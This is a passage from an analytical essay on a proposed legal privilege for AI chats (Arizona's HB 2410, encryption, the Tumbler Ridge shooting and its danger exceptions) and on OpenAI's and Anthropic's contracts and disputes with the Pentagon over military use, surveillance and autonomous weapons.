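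Barczentewicz adds that a government could order a company to stop encrypting future conversations, so encryption may need legal protection to last. He also thinks encryption would strengthen the argument for a privilege, since a company that makes itself unable to read conversations shows that it takes confidentiality seriously. Encryption would also remove much of the basis for Rakoff's finding that Heppner had no reason to expect confidentiality.

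Without such a limit, the proposal is hard to defend. The Center asks why courts should be unable to see chats that the provider can examine for training or advertising, and suggests that a credible privilege might require providers to be technically unable, or legally forbidden, to access them. Targeted advertising is harder to excuse than training, because it uses what a person said to sell that person something, while training is unlikely to reveal details linked to a named person to anyone else. Barczentewicz notes that doctors and lawyers may also use what they hear to sell further services, but they have to act in the client's interest. OpenAI has no comparable professional duty, and it has argued in court that its users agreed to the disclosure of their prompts. If OpenAI gave up access, it would lose training data and some advertising, and this would be better evidence of its commitment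 than another call for legislation.

### Danger, and the Tumbler Ridge account

Locking the company out would also make it harder for OpenAI to notice a user who is planning to kill someone. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published shortly before the interview, OpenAI said it might report imminent threats against others to the police but was not reporting self-harm, out of respect for privacy. Altman was therefore describing a change when he told Carlson that calling the authorities about suicidal young people would be reasonable, though he added that this was "not yet like a final position", according to The Singju Post's transcript. His post six days later committed OpenAI to making such calls for minors. For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a gentler alternative, in which a user can name someone for the company to notify if the user seems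 to need support.

The hardest case so far is the February 2026 mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that software had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account, human reviewers had examined it, and OpenAI had banned it in June 2025. The company did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The attacker then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

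By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria and could report a user even if they had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that the company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

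British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and its leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that survivors allege a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims. No court has tested these allegations, but the suits give OpenAI a financial reason to report more people, including some who intended no harm.

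A privilege need not prevent such warnings. Every serious version has an exception for danger, but it is hard to decide where that exception should stop. Gilman would require disclosure when an AI service reasonably believes that a user poses an immediate danger "or has already caused harm". The second condition would remove much of the privilege's protection. A driver who tells her lawyer that she hit a cyclist has already caused harm, and attorney-client privilege exists to protect conversations like that one.

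### Whom the privilege would shield

British Columbia also asked OpenAI for the attacker's chats, and OpenAI refused. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said, "We should all be asking them why." The refusal may have been routine, since OpenAI generally requires legal process before it discloses content. But the chats would show what OpenAI knew and how ChatGPT replied, so they could be the main evidence against the company.

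This is what Robbins means when he warns that a privilege would entrench corporate secrecy. The Center presumes that the privilege would belong to the user. If so, a family suing over what ChatGPT told their child could probably waive it, but the victims of a violent user could not, because only the attacker could waive it. The danger exception might give them access to the chats in a case like Tumbler Ridge. It would be safer to bar providers from relying on the privilege in any lawsuit about their own conduct, which HB 2410 would not have done.

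OpenAI has its own interest in an AI privilege, since Altman revived the idea in June 2025, when the company was a defendant and chats were evidence against it. But the privilege he describes would have been of limited use against *The New York Times*, because it would cover people seeking medical or legal help, while the newspapers were mainly looking for copies of their articles.

### One user, three messages

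Suppose HB 2410 had become law and a man in Arizona typed three messages into ChatGPT. He asks whether drinking is making his hands shake, and then whether he must report that he hit a parked car last night and drove off. Then he writes that he will shoot his neighbour on Saturday.

| Message | HB 2410, in an Arizona court | OpenAI's stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | Probably privileged, as with a doctor | None applies |
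| Legal question | Probably privileged, as with a lawyer | None applies, as the harm is past |
| Threat | Probably not privileged | Human review, then police if the risk is imminent and credible |

The medical question is the simplest. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026), the state already protects what patients tell doctors about any physical or mental disorder, so the owner of the parked car could not use the message to show that the man drinks. The legal question would be protected for a similar reason, but attorney-client privilege does not cover help with a crime, so the question would lose that protection if he had asked how to hide the damage from the police.

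Whether the bill would protect the threat is harder to determine. It covers a person who "sought the advice" of an AI, and making a threat is not seeking advice. But if he had made the threat while asking for help with his temper, a judge would have to decide which profession's privilege to apply to ChatGPT, and the threat's protection could depend on that choice. Arizona's privilege for behavioural-health professionals has an exception when a client's condition indicates a clear and imminent danger, but the fact sheet lists no such exception for doctors, lawyers or clergy.

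OpenAI's exceptions govern only what the company does, so they would not settle that question. HB 2410 would not stop OpenAI from reporting the threat. Without a law like HB 2410, the company's policy of leaving the first two messages alone would not stop a court from obtaining them.

### Mass surveillance

An AI privilege would be a rule of evidence, so it would be a weak defence against the mass surveillance that Carlson feared. An agency that only wants to know who is angry at the government may never go to court.

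A privilege would not stop the police from collecting the chats. Roth and Wexler note that courts have consistently refused to block warrants for stored messages in advance because of privilege. The government seizes the material first, then a separate team or a court-appointed outsider may remove what is privileged. This can protect a defendant at trial, but someone will already have read the chats.

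Encryption would protect users more than an AI privilege would, because a government cannot search millions of conversations that it cannot read, at least until it forces the company to change the system. OpenAI, however, already uses software to monitor what users type on a very large scale for safety, and its staff report some users to the police. After Tumbler Ridge, there is a strong argument for doing this to prevent killings. But a government could order OpenAI to use the same software to find dissenters, and an AI privilege would not prevent it.

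## Military use: Altman's answer and OpenAI's defence work

The only military use Altman ruled out to Carlson was building attack drones. For everything else, he relied on his contrast between rifles and kitchen knives, which depends on what a product is for. He implied that ChatGPT is like the knife, because people mostly use it for harmless things, and hardly anyone thinks selling kitchen knives is wrong.

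The comparison works for the case Altman described, in which a soldier asks ordinary ChatGPT for advice about his job. OpenAI did not design ChatGPT for soldiers and cannot know in advance what they will ask, and much of their work is paperwork, maintenance and training.

The knife comparison fails when the army is the customer, because Altman's own test was purpose, and a contract can change the purpose of a general tool. Suppose a knife maker signs a contract to make an army's knives more useful in combat and sends staff to show the troops how to use them. Even if the steel is the same as in the shop, he can no longer call the deaths a side effect, because the buyer has told him what the knives are for.

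Carlson's point that some of the advice would pertain to killing exposes another problem with the knife comparison. Unlike a knife, a language model that sifts reports or ranks possible targets may affect whom an army attacks, even if an officer makes the final decision. If the model mistakes a clinic for a barracks and the officer has two minutes to check, the mistake may well go through. Altman's promise about drones covers only the last step of an attack, not the earlier ones, where a chatbot is most useful. An intelligence analyst would have been a better comparison. People hold analysts partly responsible for a strike on the wrong building, but not for routine office tasks such as helping a colleague write a leave request.

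### What OpenAI had already agreed to

When Carlson interviewed Altman in 2025, OpenAI no longer had a general ban on military use. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, had banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare", as The Intercept (2024) reported when OpenAI deleted the second phrase. OpenAI kept a rule against using its services to harm people or develop weapons. According to *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools* (Robson, 2024), a spokesperson said that some national security work nevertheless fitted the company's mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was already working on with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

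Read literally, a ban on harming people rules out most of what an army does in battle. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix would not say whether the ban ruled out military use in general, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*. Sarah Myers West, who runs a research group critical of the AI industry, called the remaining language "vague" and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it (AI Now Institute's *OpenAI quietly deletes ban on using ChatGPT for military and warfare*). OpenAI had therefore been unclear about military use twenty months before Altman expressed uncertainty about it to Carlson.

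OpenAI employees have said that the Pentagon used OpenAI's models in 2023, despite the old ban, through Microsoft, whose service did not have to follow OpenAI's policies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. The kitchen knife argument is strongest here because a maker has little say over a wholesaler's customers, although OpenAI had chosen Microsoft as its wholesaler.

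After dropping the ban, OpenAI moved closer to the military. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), to its board. Later that year it partnered with the arms maker Anduril to combine its models with Anduril's data on drone threats (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Defending against drones is compatible with a promise not to build attack drones, but it is still work on a combat system.

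In June 2025, three months before the interview, OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI mentioned data analysis and cybersecurity as likely uses. In July the Pentagon announced awards with the same ceiling to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). Journalists later sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In the papers, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "enhance military decision making", for uses including "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

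Altman told Carlson he did not know how soldiers used ChatGPT. That may be true, but OpenAI had signed a contract to help the Pentagon make decisions. The Pentagon had already announced the contract, so Altman could have mentioned it without revealing any secrets.

### The agreement for classified use

By early 2026 the Pentagon was demanding that AI companies allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic ran out, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks.

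OpenAI announced the deal the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. None of these forbids killing, and the deal appears to allow a model to help choose a target if a person approves the strike. OpenAI's answer to Carlson's original question was now in effect yes, as long as a human decides.

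Even that condition is weaker in the contract than in the red line. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", except that the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". But no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The main policy, a Pentagon directive, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. The Pentagon interprets that phrase itself and can rewrite the directive.

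OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if they change later. In the passages OpenAI published, however, the directive's date appears only in a sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control has no date.

OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It will run the models only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices. It keeps control of its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring software around a model, and its own security-cleared engineers will work alongside the military. Keeping the model off the drone is a serious obstacle to a fully autonomous weapon, but a model in a data centre can still suggest targets to a pilot.

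The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for constrained monitoring. The Intercept (2026) reported that, after widespread criticism, Altman said OpenAI had negotiated stricter terms. The new language, published on 2 March, bars intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies. The ban on bought data matters because, according to Warren, the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans. OpenAI added that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave it unclear what the Pentagon may do with Americans' data that it gathers incidentally.

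Altman himself called the deal "definitely rushed". On 6 March protesters displayed killer robots in front of the Capitol, and a week later employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Critics often complained that outsiders could not check OpenAI's assurances because the company had published only parts of the contract.

In contract papers released in September, The Intercept found that OpenAI had agreed to embed engineers in "warfighting support settings", which could include the commands that run military operations. But the government had blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". OpenAI told the outlet that the signed agreement contains its red lines.

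In another of the released files, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines requests. A model's refusals can stop a forbidden use even when nobody from the company is watching. OpenAI said the file was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the file was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It remains unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to the wording, but its account confirms that the Pentagon asked for it.

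Altman's public tone has become more confident. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had stepped down as Army secretary in September and had promoted cheap battlefield drones in that job. Rogelberg reports that Altman said the United States had an "extraordinary opportunity" to spread "democratic AI" with other countries. In that remark Altman was arguing about whose AI other countries should adopt, and he didn't say how he feels about OpenAI's AI being used to kill.

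### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic allowed military use of its model Claude, within limits. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). When the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses", Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

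| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data |
| What the company can see | Not the Pentagon's prompts | Use in the cloud, through its own monitoring software and staff |

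Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two contradictory penalties. He would either declare it a "supply chain risk", and so a danger to national security, or declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing business with the company. OpenAI said it opposed the designation and had asked the government to offer all AI companies the terms it had received. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

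Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude mid-operation, but Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. She also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, so the ruling does not oblige it to buy on Anthropic's terms.

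On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May he had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). These worries also apply to OpenAI's models. In the California case the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

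Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and the Pentagon may keep excluding Claude under the law that the appeals court considered. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

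The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI makes the Pentagon's case against Anthropic harder to believe. The Pentagon said it feared that a supplier could interfere with a model during a war, but Anthropic could not do this. It then signed with OpenAI, which has said publicly that it will run and update its own safety software on the Pentagon's system. This fits Lin's conclusion that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out.

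### Who should set the limits

Hegseth's principle is more defensible than his treatment of Anthropic. He wrote that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more moderately that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in military operations. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him he would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Amodei himself agrees that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

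The Pentagon also says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, Anthropic's two limits would have barely restricted it. The Pentagon's supporters can answer that it was defending the principle, not those particular uses.

The appeal to elected government is weakest where elected representatives have made no decision. In practice, "lawful" then covers anything Congress has not yet prohibited. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, and according to Warren, it had not given Congress the terms by July.

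Those who want companies to set limits by contract can argue that the companies know best where their models fail. A parachute maker can warn that its product is unsafe below a certain height without taking over the army's decisions. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on similar grounds. But his objection to surveillance was partly moral, and Anthropic said that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Hegseth's complaint is stronger here because voters never chose those values.

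The strictest position is that companies should refuse all lethal uses, as OpenAI's policy did on paper until 2024. A company that takes no part in killing does not have to judge which killings are justified. OpenAI replies that the people defending the United States should have the best tools, especially as the country's adversaries adopt AI. Refusing also may not save anyone, since Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and within about two months he had eight. A company can still decline to take part in something that will happen without it, but it then gives up its chance to influence how the military uses AI, which is much of what both OpenAI and Anthropic say they want.

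Whether contractual limits are a workable compromise depends on whether the supplier can detect violations. Lin's order describes Anthropic's limits as "purely contractual", because the company can neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor block them. The US military reportedly used Claude in bombing Iran, including for "target identification". An American airstrike on the first day of that war killed 120 schoolchildren, and when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part, he said he did not know (The Intercept).

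OpenAI says its monitoring software and cleared staff will let it verify that the Pentagon respects its red lines. That would be a considerable advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, but the public cannot check this claim while the oversight section stays secret. If OpenAI finds a violation, it says its remedy is to terminate the contract, which would not help anyone the military had already killed.
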